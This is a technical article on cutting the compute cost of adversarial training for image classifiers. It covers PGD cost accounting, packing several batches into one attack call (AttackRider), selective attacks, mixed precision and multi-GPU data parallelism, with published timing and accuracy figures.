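# Parallel and distributed computing to reduce the cost of adversarial defences in deep learning

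## Why adversarial defences are expensive and which parts can run in parallel

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, and an ordinary network has almost no resistance to it. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.03% of the test photographs correctly, but none of them after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

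Researchers have proposed many defences and broken most of them. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training, has held up better than the rest. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) still count it among the most effective defences. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) argue that an effective defence exists and that the problem persists because this defence requires so much computation.

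Adversarial training is expensive because it runs a simulated attack before every update to a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers the network uses to compute its output. In ordinary training, each update takes one forward pass and one backward pass over a batch of labelled examples. The forward pass computes the outputs and the loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight, and the program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The attack adds several more forward and backward passes to each update.

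### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input from the data distribution D, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input, S for the set of changes the attacker may make, and L for the loss. S commonly contains every change that alters each input value by at most ε. The inner maximum corresponds to the attack, which is the permitted change that raises the loss on an input the most. The outer minimum corresponds to training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low under that attack.

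No formula yields the inner maximum for a deep network, so training programs search for it. The default method, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in K successive steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient in this formula is taken with respect to the input, and the weights stay fixed. Each attack step runs a forward and a backward pass on the current version of the input, keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and moves every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips the result back into the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in that range and took 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

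After the last attack step, the program updates the weights on the changed input as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima, because the gradient at the worst-case input then gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, so Mądry and colleagues tested the method experimentally and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

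Single-step adversarial training sets K = 1. Its oldest form, the fast gradient sign method, moves the input once by the full ε from its original position. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) made the method competitive by starting from a random point within ε of the input, but training can still fail suddenly, and the model then loses all resistance to multi-step attacks.

### Counting the passes

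Each attack step needs a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass down to the input. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that this takes about as much computation as the pass that computes the weight gradients. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per batch, and adversarial training with K attack steps needs K more, so it should take about K + 1 times as long. With K = 1, that is about twice as long, and Wong and colleagues also count one epoch (one sweep through the training set) of single-step adversarial training as two ordinary epochs.

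The slow-down is less than K + 1 if the software skips the weight gradients during the attack. A backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and also computes the gradient for the weights, but an attack needs only the first of these. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), on language models, estimates that an attack step takes about 4ND arithmetic operations for N weights and D tokens of text. Under the standard approximation behind that estimate, a full training pass takes 6ND, so an attack step takes two thirds as many operations and the slow-down is 1 + 2K/3. If the program computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them, the slow-down is still K + 1.

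Published running times can be used to check both formulas. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (2025), which introduced AttackRider, a method for filling idle hardware during attacks, calls K = 10 a common setting. It quotes 45.22 hours for PGD training of a WideResNet-34-10, an image network with 46 million weights, against 3.88 hours for ordinary training. The ratio is a little over 11.6, compared with K + 1 = 11. Zhang and colleagues made these measurements in 2019 and also timed smaller values of K. Shafahi and colleagues published comparable times that year for a similar network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

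| Measurement | K | Ordinary training (min) | PGD training (min) | Slow-down | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 233 | 1,134 | 4.9 | 4 | 3.0 |
| same | 5 | 233 | 1,574 | 6.8 | 6 | 4.3 |
| same | 10 | 233 | 2,713 | 11.6 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 | 5,418 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 | 2,053 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
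| same | 7 | 811 | 5,157 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

The CIFAR-100 times increase almost exactly linearly with the number of attack steps. Each step adds about 621 minutes, or 0.77 of a training pass, to the 811 minutes of ordinary training, which falls between the two formulas. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, each further step adds about 226 minutes, close to one ordinary run, but there is also a fixed excess of roughly another ordinary run. They state 105 epochs for the PGD runs and give no figure for the ordinary one, so a difference in schedule may explain part of the excess. The near match between 11.6 and 11 is therefore weaker support for the formula than it looks. K + 1 is still a good enough rule of thumb, since it is within about a quarter of all six ratios.

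The obvious way to reduce computation is to lower K, but this also reduces robustness. When Zhang and colleagues tested their networks with a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attack) was 47.04% for K = 10, 43.85% for K = 5 and 39.18% for K = 3. Most research on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training has still focused on changing the passes. Johnson and Rim survey methods that reuse gradients from one update to the next, methods that lower K and correct the resulting instability, and methods that replace the attack with a penalty term in the loss. Parallel computing can leave the passes as they are and change only where and when they run.

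### Independent work and sequential work

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the running time of adversarial training as proportional to the number of passes per example times the number of examples times the number of epochs. Parallel hardware directly speeds up only the work across examples, and only within one batch at a time.

The attacks on the examples in a batch are independent, because the worst change to one photograph depends only on that photograph, its label and the current weights. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small cores, can therefore take the same attack step for all the examples at once, and several GPUs can divide the examples between them. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, is a partial exception to this independence because it can compute averages over the whole batch.

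Random restarts are also independent. Each restart runs PGD on the same input from a different random starting point, and the tester keeps the most damaging result. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 91.8% under one run of 100 steps, and 90.4% under 20 restarts of 40 steps. The 20 restarts take eight times as many attack steps in total as the 100-step run, but each is only 40 steps long, so with enough devices this stronger test would also finish sooner. Restarts are of little use in training, because each example gets a new random start every epoch, and Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting within a batch.

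Attacks on test images can be parallelised the most, because the weights no longer change. Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models with 50 steps and 10 restarts, or up to 500 attack steps per image. For all 10,000 test images, that is up to 5 million steps, about as much work as twelve epochs of training with K = 7. The longest sequence of steps that must run one after another is 50.

Training has a far longer chain of sequential steps. Attack step t + 1 needs the gradient at the point that step t reached, so the K steps on one example cannot run in parallel. The weight update needs the finished adversarial examples. The attack on the next batch needs the updated weights, unless the training method allows adversarial examples computed against older weights. Each update therefore requires K + 1 sequential passes, however many devices are available.

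In Zhang and colleagues' run with K = 10, each update takes 11 passes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 256 give 196 updates per epoch, or 20,580 over 105 epochs. The whole run is therefore a chain of 226,380 passes. If unlimited hardware cut every pass to ten milliseconds, adversarial training would take about 38 minutes, still 11 times as long as ordinary training on the same schedule, which would take about three and a half. Larger batches would shorten the chain by reducing the number of updates per epoch, but they also change how the network learns.

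### Sharing the work among devices

The standard way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Each device holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. For the attack, nothing more is necessary: a device that has the weights can run all K steps on its own examples without contacting the others. For the weight update, the devices have to agree. *Multi-Dataset Inverse Problem Solving with Distributed Generative AI* (2026) sets out why this is possible: the gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its equal parts,

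$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

so n devices can compute the parts at the same time and combine them afterwards. The combining step is the all-reduce. *TAGC* (2025) describes its result: every device ends up with the same average gradient, and so makes the same change to its copy of the weights.

Each weight update requires an all-reduce, and the amount of data to combine grows with the size of the model. A network with 46 million weights has 92 megabytes of gradients at two bytes per value, the format *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses in its calculation. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, can reduce the time spent waiting for the exchange by starting it while the backward pass is still running, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains.

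Three measures describe the effect of adding devices. Speed-up is the running time before a change divided by the running time after it. Parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of devices grew. For example, if eight GPUs finish a job six times as fast as one GPU, their parallel efficiency is 6/8, or 75%. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time in hours, which is roughly what hardware owners charge for.

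Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, sets a ceiling on the speed-up. If a share p of the original running time divides evenly among n devices and the rest does not divide at all, then

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

and no number of devices can push the speed-up past 1/(1 − p). Take an invented job of 45 hours on one GPU, of which 95% divides. The ceiling is 20.

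| GPUs | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | Running time (hours) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 74% | 7.6 | 61 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 24% | 2.9 | 187 |
| 256 | 18.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 619 |

Running time falls and GPU-hours rise in every row. Moving from 64 to 256 GPUs saves half an hour but uses 432 more GPU-hours. Someone with a deadline might accept that, but someone with a fixed budget would do best to stay on one GPU and wait. Under this law, GPU-hours equal the one-GPU running time divided by the efficiency, so adding GPUs can at best keep them level.

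The law is also optimistic because it leaves out the time devices spend communicating with each other. In ordinary training, the effect of this communication varies widely. *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (2026) cites near-linear scaling over hundreds of workers, which trained a classifier in one hour on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. *DBLP* (2026) collects reports of higher communication overhead, including one system that spent 47% of its training time on communication and another that, on 32 GPUs, spent 90%.

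Communication should slow adversarial training less than ordinary training, because K + 1 passes share a single all-reduce. If communication takes 47% of an ordinary training step, adding ten attack steps, each as long as the computation in that step, reduces its share to about 7%. A share of 90% would drop to 45%. These estimates assume that each pass takes as long as it does in ordinary training. This assumption can fail when per-device batches are small, because every attack call has a fixed overhead that does not shrink with the number of examples.

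Shafahi and colleagues report that by 2019 one group had used 128 GPUs, and another 53, for adversarial training on ImageNet. They judged clusters of that size to be far beyond the reach of most organisations.

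## Using one GPU fully when generating attacks

A GPU is fast only when it has enough examples to work on. Each attack step consists of many kernels, small programs that the computer's main processor starts on the GPU one after another. Starting a kernel takes about as long for one image as for a hundred, and the time needed to allocate memory and synchronise the processor with the GPU also hardly depends on the number of images. Together these delays set a minimum time for an attack call, the complete K-step attack on one set of examples. With a small batch, the GPU finishes its arithmetic early and is partly idle for the rest of that time.

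*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) timed PGD on a single GPU at different batch sizes. Smaller batches shortened each attack call, but each reduction in batch size saved less time than the last. Halving the batch size doubles the number of calls per epoch, so the total time rises unless each call takes at most half as long. The estimated attack time for a complete CIFAR-10 training run fell as the batch size grew, with diminishing returns.

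### Overhead throughput

Zhan, Wang and Xiong, in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, defined a measure of this idle capacity called the overhead throughput, O. It is the largest amount of data, in batches, for which the fixed overhead still accounts for most of an attack call's running time. The running time stays nearly flat up to O batches, then grows in proportion to the data.

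A simplified formula describes this shape. If the fixed time is T₀ and the hardware can attack R examples per second, a call on |X| examples takes about

$$T(X) \approx \max\left(T_0,\ \frac{|X|}{R}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad O \approx \frac{T_0 R}{m}$$

where m is the batch size. Faster hardware and smaller networks raise R and therefore O, while larger batches lower O. A longer fixed delay also raises O, so a high value can indicate either fast hardware or slow start-up.

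To measure O, a programmer times the attack on increasing numbers of dummy images and notes where the running time starts to climb faster. Dummy images work because the amount of computation depends on the network and the image size, not on what the images show. The curve bends gradually, and Zhan, Wang and Xiong acknowledge that people could read different values from it. They measured four combinations with K = 10 and batches of 128 small images. ResNet-18 is an image network with 11 million weights, about a quarter as many as WideResNet-34-10.

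| Network | Hardware | O (batches) | Images per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | four Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | 6.0 | 768 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | four Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | 3.0 | 384 |
| ResNet-18 | one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 1.0 | 128 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 0.125 | 16 |

### Packing several batches into one attack

AttackRider uses the idle capacity to attack several batches in the time of one. In its simplest form, it repeats four steps:

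1. Read b batches of m examples each.
2. Run the K-step attack on all b × m examples in one call, against the current weights.
3. Shuffle the resulting adversarial examples and divide them into b batches of the original size.
4. Update the weights b times, once with each batch.

Only the first update uses adversarial examples computed against the current weights. By the sixth, the examples are five updates out of date. Zhan, Wang and Xiong give two reasons why these stale examples should still be useful. Examples that fool one network often fool a similar one, and the network changes little over a few updates. Mixing examples of different ages may also make the training data more varied. Other researchers have studied the effect of staleness more systematically, in methods that run attacks and updates at the same time.

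The speed-up follows from counting attacks and updates. Ordinary adversarial training on b batches needs b attack calls and b updates, while AttackRider needs one attack call and b updates. If an attack call takes T_atk in both cases and an update takes T_upd, then, as Zhan, Wang and Xiong derive,

$$S = \frac{bT_{\text{atk}} + bT_{\text{upd}}}{T_{\text{atk}} + bT_{\text{upd}}} = \frac{b\sigma + b}{\sigma + b}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{T_{\text{atk}}}{T_{\text{upd}}}$$

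With ten attack steps per update, σ is about 10, so packing six batches gives 66/16, or 4.13. The 66 and 16 are also the numbers of sequential passes. Six batches normally need 66, while AttackRider needs 10 for the attack and 6 for the updates.

As b increases, S approaches σ + 1, at which adversarial training would take only as long as ordinary training. But the formula stops applying once b exceeds O, because each added batch then makes the attack call take longer.

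### Measured time and accuracy

Zhan, Wang and Xiong trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs on the server with four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a widely used, fixed set of four attacks for testing image classifiers.

| Batches per attack call (b) | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up | Training time (min) | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
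| 1 (ordinary PGD training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 162 | 46.72% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 92 | 46.75% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.33 | 70 | 46.93% |
| 4 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 58 | 46.80% |
| 5 | 3.67 | 3.15 | 52 | 46.95% |
| 6 | 4.13 | 3.42 | 47 | 46.77% |

The training times fit the formula 24 + 138/b minutes to within a minute. This suggests that the attacks originally took about 138 minutes and everything else 24, so σ was closer to 6 than to 10. Zhan, Wang and Xiong attribute the difference to fixed overheads in both the attack and the update, which counting passes leaves out. At b = 6 the attacks take only about 23 minutes, so even an attack that took no time would cut the remaining training time by no more than half.

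Robust accuracy shows no trend across the six rows. Accuracy on unchanged images fell slightly, from 84.76% to 83.99%. All six results share a weakness, because Zhan, Wang and Xiong used the test images themselves to choose which version of the network to evaluate in each run, picking the one that did best against a 20-step PGD attack.

Dividing the examples into separate updates was essential. When Zhan, Wang and Xiong used all six batches in one update, training took only 32 minutes, but AutoAttack accuracy fell to 42.58%. They attribute such losses to larger and less frequent updates, a problem that also arises when many machines share a large batch. Leaving out the shuffle had little effect on PGD training, which reached 46.54% accuracy.

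On other datasets, the speedup depended on O, as the formula predicts. For CIFAR-100, where O was again 6, training time fell from 166 to 48 minutes and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 24.62% to 23.92%. For TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, O was 2 and training time fell only from 340 to 228 minutes. AttackRider also shortened training on Jannis, a dataset of numerical tables, from 29 to 11 minutes, with almost no change in robust accuracy.

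Packing also makes single-step training less attractive on such a server. N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from stronger random noise, took 36 minutes on CIFAR-10 and reached 43.60% under AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD training with AttackRider took 11 minutes longer and scored about three percentage points higher. TDAT, a more elaborate single-step method, is more competitive. It reached 46.81% in 58 minutes, or 46.51% in 42 minutes with packing. Packing has less attack time to save in these single-step methods because their σ is 1 or less. With σ = 1 and b = 6, the predicted speed-up is only 1.71, and N-FGSM achieved 1.50.

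All of these training runs used four GPUs, so they are limited evidence about a single one. For ResNet-18 on one RTX 4090, O is 1.0, so a batch of 128 images already fills the card, and packing in a second batch would roughly double the attack time. Part of the four-GPU server's high O may come from the overhead of using four cards. Both card types use the same Nvidia chip design, so suppose that four RTX 6000 cards process images about four times as fast as one RTX 4090. The formula for O then implies that the fixed delay on the server is about 1.5 times as long as on the single card, and an ordinary batch of 128 would take longer on four cards than on one. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that anyone training a small network should time a single card before packing batches on several.

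### Why attacking fewer examples may save no time

Several earlier methods took the opposite approach and attacked only part of each batch. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) selects examples to attack based on how close they lie to the model's decision boundary. It distinguishes three kinds: outliers, which the model gets wrong even without an attack; boundary examples, which the model gets right until an attack changes them; and robust examples, which the model gets right even under attack.

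Hua and colleagues tested how much each group mattered on MNIST by leaving one group at a time unattacked. Ordinary PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 90.6%. Robust accuracy never exceeded 40% without attacks on boundary examples, but reached 89.2% without attacks on robust examples. Leaving outliers unattacked did no harm.

The groups are known for certain only after an attack, so BulletTrain has to predict them. It computes the variance of the model's output probabilities for each unchanged image, since a low variance indicates an uncertain prediction, and gives the number a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Negative values mark outliers. Among the rest, the lowest values mark boundary examples, and the recent robust accuracy determines how many examples to count as robust. In the main experiments, boundary examples received ten attack steps, robust examples at most two and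 outliers none. Counting the work gives the speed-up

$$S = \frac{K+1}{f_{\text{boundary}}K + f_{\text{robust}}K_{\text{robust}} + 1}$$

where each f is the share of examples in a group. With 28% boundary examples, 54% robust examples and two steps for the latter, S is about 2.3. On a single GPU, Hua and colleagues measured 2.2 for a WideResNet-34-10, whose training had originally taken 44.78 hours. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss combines errors on unchanged and attacked images. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 56.35%, compared with 56.61% for the original method.

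On the server with four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, the same idea saved no time. BulletTrain took 173 minutes to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 162 for plain PGD training. If 30% of a batch of 128 needs a full attack, the call covers about 38 images, but with O = 6 it takes as long as a call on 768. The short extra attack on robust examples probably made BulletTrain slower than attacking everything. For a WideResNet-34-10 on one RTX 4090, O corresponds to just 16 images, so cutting the batch from 128 to 38 still saves time.

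Hua and colleagues' formula requires hardware that is already busy, although they describe it as assuming unlimited parallel hardware. With unlimited hardware, the running time would depend on the longest chain of steps, which is still ten because the boundary examples need all of them.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Dynamic Batch-level Attack Control* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents DBAC, which attacks a random part of each batch and increases that part during training. According to Zhan, Wang and Xiong, Jung and colleagues had already noticed the fixed overhead and proposed attacking several batches at once, but gave no way to determine how many a given GPU could take. DBAC took 167 minutes on the same server. With five batches per call, it took 51 minutes and reached 46.36% accuracy under AutoAttack.

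Partial attacks do allow more batches to fit into one call. If the call has room for e full batches and each batch contributes a fraction F of its examples, it can cover

$$b = \lceil e/F \rceil$$

batches. With e = 2 and F = 0.3, b is 7. AttackRider with e = 2 cut BulletTrain's time from 173 to 58 minutes, with AutoAttack accuracy falling from 45.58% to 45.01%. Plain PGD training with AttackRider was both faster, at 47 minutes, and more robust, at 46.77%, although BulletTrain kept a higher accuracy on unchanged images. With e = 6, a call covered 13.6 of BulletTrain's batches on average and training took 38 minutes, but AutoAttack accuracy dropped to 44.08%. Zhan, Wang and Xiong attribute the losses at larger e to staleness. Shuffling also matters more here, because it spreads attacked and unattacked images evenly over the updates. For BulletTrain with the TRADES loss, leaving it out reduced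 AutoAttack accuracy from 48.50% to 43.52%.

A GPU can also use idle capacity to run several attacks on the same batch, which creates no stale examples. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) tested MultiGrad, a single-step method that computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the input values for which all three gradients have the same sign. On CIFAR-10, it reached a robust accuracy of 47.85% under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 45.10% for single-step training from one random start. Running the three gradient computations one after another nearly doubled the training time, from 22.5 to 43.9 minutes. *ZeroGrad* suggests spreading them over several GPUs, but a single GPU with O of at least 3 should be able to run them together in about the time of one.

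### Large networks and large batches

AttackRider gives no speed-up when O is below 1, because each batch already takes longer than the fixed overhead. Packing b batches together then makes the attack call take about b times as long. Zhan, Wang and Xiong therefore exclude large pre-trained vision and language models from AttackRider's intended uses.

Image size matters as much as the number of weights. They estimate the work as the number of weights times the input size, because a convolutional network applies its filters across the whole image. By this estimate, ResNet-18 needs 49 times as much work for a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common size for ImageNet, as for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. On the four-GPU server, O was at least 2 for seven of the ten combinations of network and image size they compared. The other three all used 224 × 224 images, and two of them used MobileNetV2, a network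 designed for phones.

Large batches also use up the idle capacity. If 768 images fill the hardware, a training method that already uses batches of 768 leaves no room for packing. This applies to many of the strongest published image defences, because they train on large amounts of generated images and can use large batches. The best candidates for packing are therefore small networks for mobile devices, models for tabular data, and models that need frequent retraining on new data.

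### Mixed precision

Even when the GPU is already busy, a programmer can make each operation faster by using lower-precision numbers. Neural networks traditionally compute with 32-bit numbers. Half precision uses 16 bits, which halves the memory traffic and lets the GPU use faster arithmetic units. Mixed-precision training runs most layers in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding.

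Golgooni and colleagues report that half precision makes single-step adversarial training nearly twice as fast without considerably affecting accuracy. However, they ran their accuracy experiments in full precision, so their tables contain no half-precision accuracies to support the claim about accuracy. In half precision, 30 epochs on an Nvidia T4 GPU took 22.5 minutes with one attack step, 33.8 with two and 124.2 with ten. Dividing these times by K + 1, for K attack steps and one weight update, gives about 11.3 minutes per pass in all three cases, so an attack step still took about as long as a weight update.

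Half precision speeds up arithmetic but not kernel launches, so by itself it should save little time on an underused GPU. By the formula for O, doubling the processing rate R while T₀ stays the same would double O, so twice as many batches would fit in a call.

Low precision is particularly risky for attacks because PGD uses the sign of every component of the input gradient. The smallest positive number in the usual 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Much smaller components become zero, and since zero has no sign, the attack leaves those input values unchanged for that step. Training programs often shrink these components further by averaging the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size of 128, or by 768 when AttackRider packs six batches together.

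The standard remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass. The program must then divide the gradients by that constant before updating weights. A sign-based attack can skip the division because a positive constant does not change any signs. However, too large a constant can push intermediate results beyond the format's upper limit of 65,504.

Rounding can also reverse the sign of a gradient component close to zero, and the attack then moves that input value a full step in the wrong direction. One such error barely changes the loss, but Golgooni and colleagues argue that tiny gradient components destabilise single-step training. When their signs flip, the attack changes abruptly and causes large weight updates, which can lead to a sudden loss of robustness. Setting the smallest 35% of components to zero prevented this on CIFAR-10. They do not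 attribute these failures to half precision, but their result suggests that rounding a component to zero may harm training less than reversing its sign.

Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, so tiny gradients don't get rounded to zero. But it is coarser. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/256 apart, which is about one level on the 0-to-255 colour scale. If an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, storing the changed image in this format loses much of the attack's fine control, so the program should keep the image in 32 bits between attack steps.

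Any error that weakens the attack when the finished model is tested makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes training on ImageNet with 30-step attacks in half precision, then testing in full 32-bit precision.

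## Splitting each training batch across several GPUs

When a batch already fills one GPU, packing more examples into each attack call saves no time. Adding GPUs can still help, because each one then attacks fewer examples. Data parallelism usually uses synchronous updates, in which no GPU changes its weights until all GPUs have contributed their gradients.

### One synchronous update

Suppose M devices share a global batch of B examples. One update of adversarial training then runs as follows:

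1. Each device reads its own B/M examples. All devices start with the same weights.
2. Each device runs all K attack steps on its own examples.
3. Each device makes one more forward and backward pass, on the finished adversarial examples, to compute its weight gradient.
4. An all-reduce averages the M weight gradients.
5. Each device applies the average to its own copy of the weights, so the copies stay identical.

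The devices exchange nothing until step 4, because only the device that holds a photograph needs the attack's gradient for that photograph. In sharded training, by contrast, each device stores only part of the weights, so the devices must exchange weights during every pass.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, describe the PyTorch module that carries out this scheme. They required training with it to be mathematically equivalent to training on one device. They rejected letting each device update its own weights and averaging the weights afterwards, because this can give very different results. Many optimisers use momentum, a running record of past gradients, and these records diverge when each device uses only its own gradients.

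Splitting a batch of fixed size across GPUs should be equivalent to processing it on one, so robustness should not change, apart from random variation. One condition is that the program averages the loss over its examples. If it sums the loss instead, the combined gradient on M GPUs is M times smaller than on one, according to PyTorch's reference page for *DistributedDataParallel*.

Batch normalisation is another problem because, by default, it uses averages over each device's own examples. With a global batch of 256, those averages cover 128 images on two GPUs but only 32 on eight. PyTorch has a synchronised version that averages over all devices, but it requires them to communicate during the forward pass. Each attack step includes a forward pass, so the devices would have to wait for each other during K + 1 forward passes per update.

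### A timing model

Let t be the time one GPU needs for one pass over the whole global batch, and c the time the devices spend on one all-reduce. If an attack step takes as long as the pass for the weight update, M devices finish an update in

$$T(M) = \frac{(K+1)\,t}{M} + c$$

A single device has nothing to average, so T(1) is just (K + 1)t. The speed-up is therefore

$$S(M) = \frac{(K+1)\,t}{(K+1)\,t/M + c} = \frac{M}{1 + \dfrac{Mc}{(K+1)\,t}}$$

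A larger K shrinks the fraction in the denominator, which brings the speed-up closer to M. The table shows this for invented values of t = 40 ms and c = 20 ms.

| Attack steps (K) | One GPU (ms) | Eight GPUs (ms) | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40 | 25 | 1.6 | 20% | 2 |
| 7 | 320 | 60 | 5.3 | 67% | 16 |
| 30 | 1,240 | 175 | 7.1 | 89% | 62 |

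The last column, (K + 1)t/c, is the speed-up that an unlimited number of GPUs would approach. It is also the number of GPUs at which efficiency falls to one half, because computation and communication then take equally long. In this example, efficiency drops below one half beyond two GPUs for ordinary training and beyond 62 for training with 30 attack steps.

On one GPU, adversarial training with K = 7 takes eight times as long as ordinary training, but on eight GPUs it takes only 2.4 times as long. The attack still requires the same amount of computation, but the ratio falls because ordinary training on eight GPUs spends most of its time waiting for the all-reduce.

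The formula assumes that a pass over one eighth of the batch takes one eighth of the time. Kernel launches and other fixed overheads prevent this when the per-device batch is small. Suppose each pass in the example takes at least 10 ms. With K = 7, an update on eight GPUs then takes 100 ms, and the speed-up drops from 5.3 to 3.2. With K = 30, it drops from 7.1 to 3.8. Adding more attack steps cannot raise it past 4, because each step also takes at least 10 ms.

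The backward pass computes the gradients of the last layers first, so the GPUs can save time by exchanging these while they compute the rest. PyTorch's design note *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) explains how the software does this. The software groups the weight gradients into buckets and attaches a hook, a small function that runs automatically, to each weight tensor. When all the gradients in a bucket are ready, the last hook to run starts an all-reduce for that bucket while the backward pass continues.

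Bucket size affects speed because many small exchanges are slow, but a single large one cannot start until the backward pass is over. The default limit is 25 megabytes, so a network with 23 million weights, whose 32-bit gradients take up 92 megabytes, needs about four buckets. Li and colleagues found that a good bucket size could make communication more than twice as efficient. On a server with two GPUs, they timed the backward pass of ResNet-152, an image network with about 60 million weights, at about 250 ms. Exchanging that many gradients took a time of the same order, so overlapping the exchange with the backward pass could hide much of the exchange time.

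In the timing model, c should therefore include only the part of the all-reduce that the devices wait for. That part can grow with M even if the network connection stays the same, because a smaller per-device batch shortens the backward pass and leaves less time for the exchange to overlap with it. None of the exchange can overlap with the attack steps, because the weight gradients are not computed until the attack is over.

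*MCCL* (2026) extends the same scheme to a group of Mac computers, where PyTorch had no way to average gradients on the GPU. The main processor and GPU in these computers share memory, so the processor can average a gradient without first copying it.

### From two GPUs to eight

In 2020, Goodwin and colleagues measured the effect of adding GPUs. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 23 million weights, on one machine with two Nvidia V100 GPUs and on four such machines (eight GPUs). Every run used 150 epochs and a global batch of 256, so the number of updates stayed the same. The attacks limited the Euclidean length of the change to an image rather than the change to each colour value.

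The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of about 258,000 larger photographs sorted into broad classes such as dogs and birds. At perfect efficiency, four times as many GPUs would make training four times as fast.

| Dataset | Attack steps (K) | 2 GPUs (hours) | 8 GPUs (hours) | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | Hours above a fourfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 43% | 0.4 |
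| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 66% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 76% | 0.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0 | 17.7 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 53% | 4.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 39.8 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 77% | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 127.5 (estimate) | 38.8 | 3.3 | 82% | 6.9 |

Efficiency rises with the number of attack steps on both datasets, as the timing model predicts. The published times have only one decimal place, but rounding cannot reverse the order of the three CIFAR-10 results. The 82% figure is less certain than the rest because seven-step training on Restricted ImageNet did not finish on two GPUs, and the 127.5 hours is an estimate, according to a footnote.

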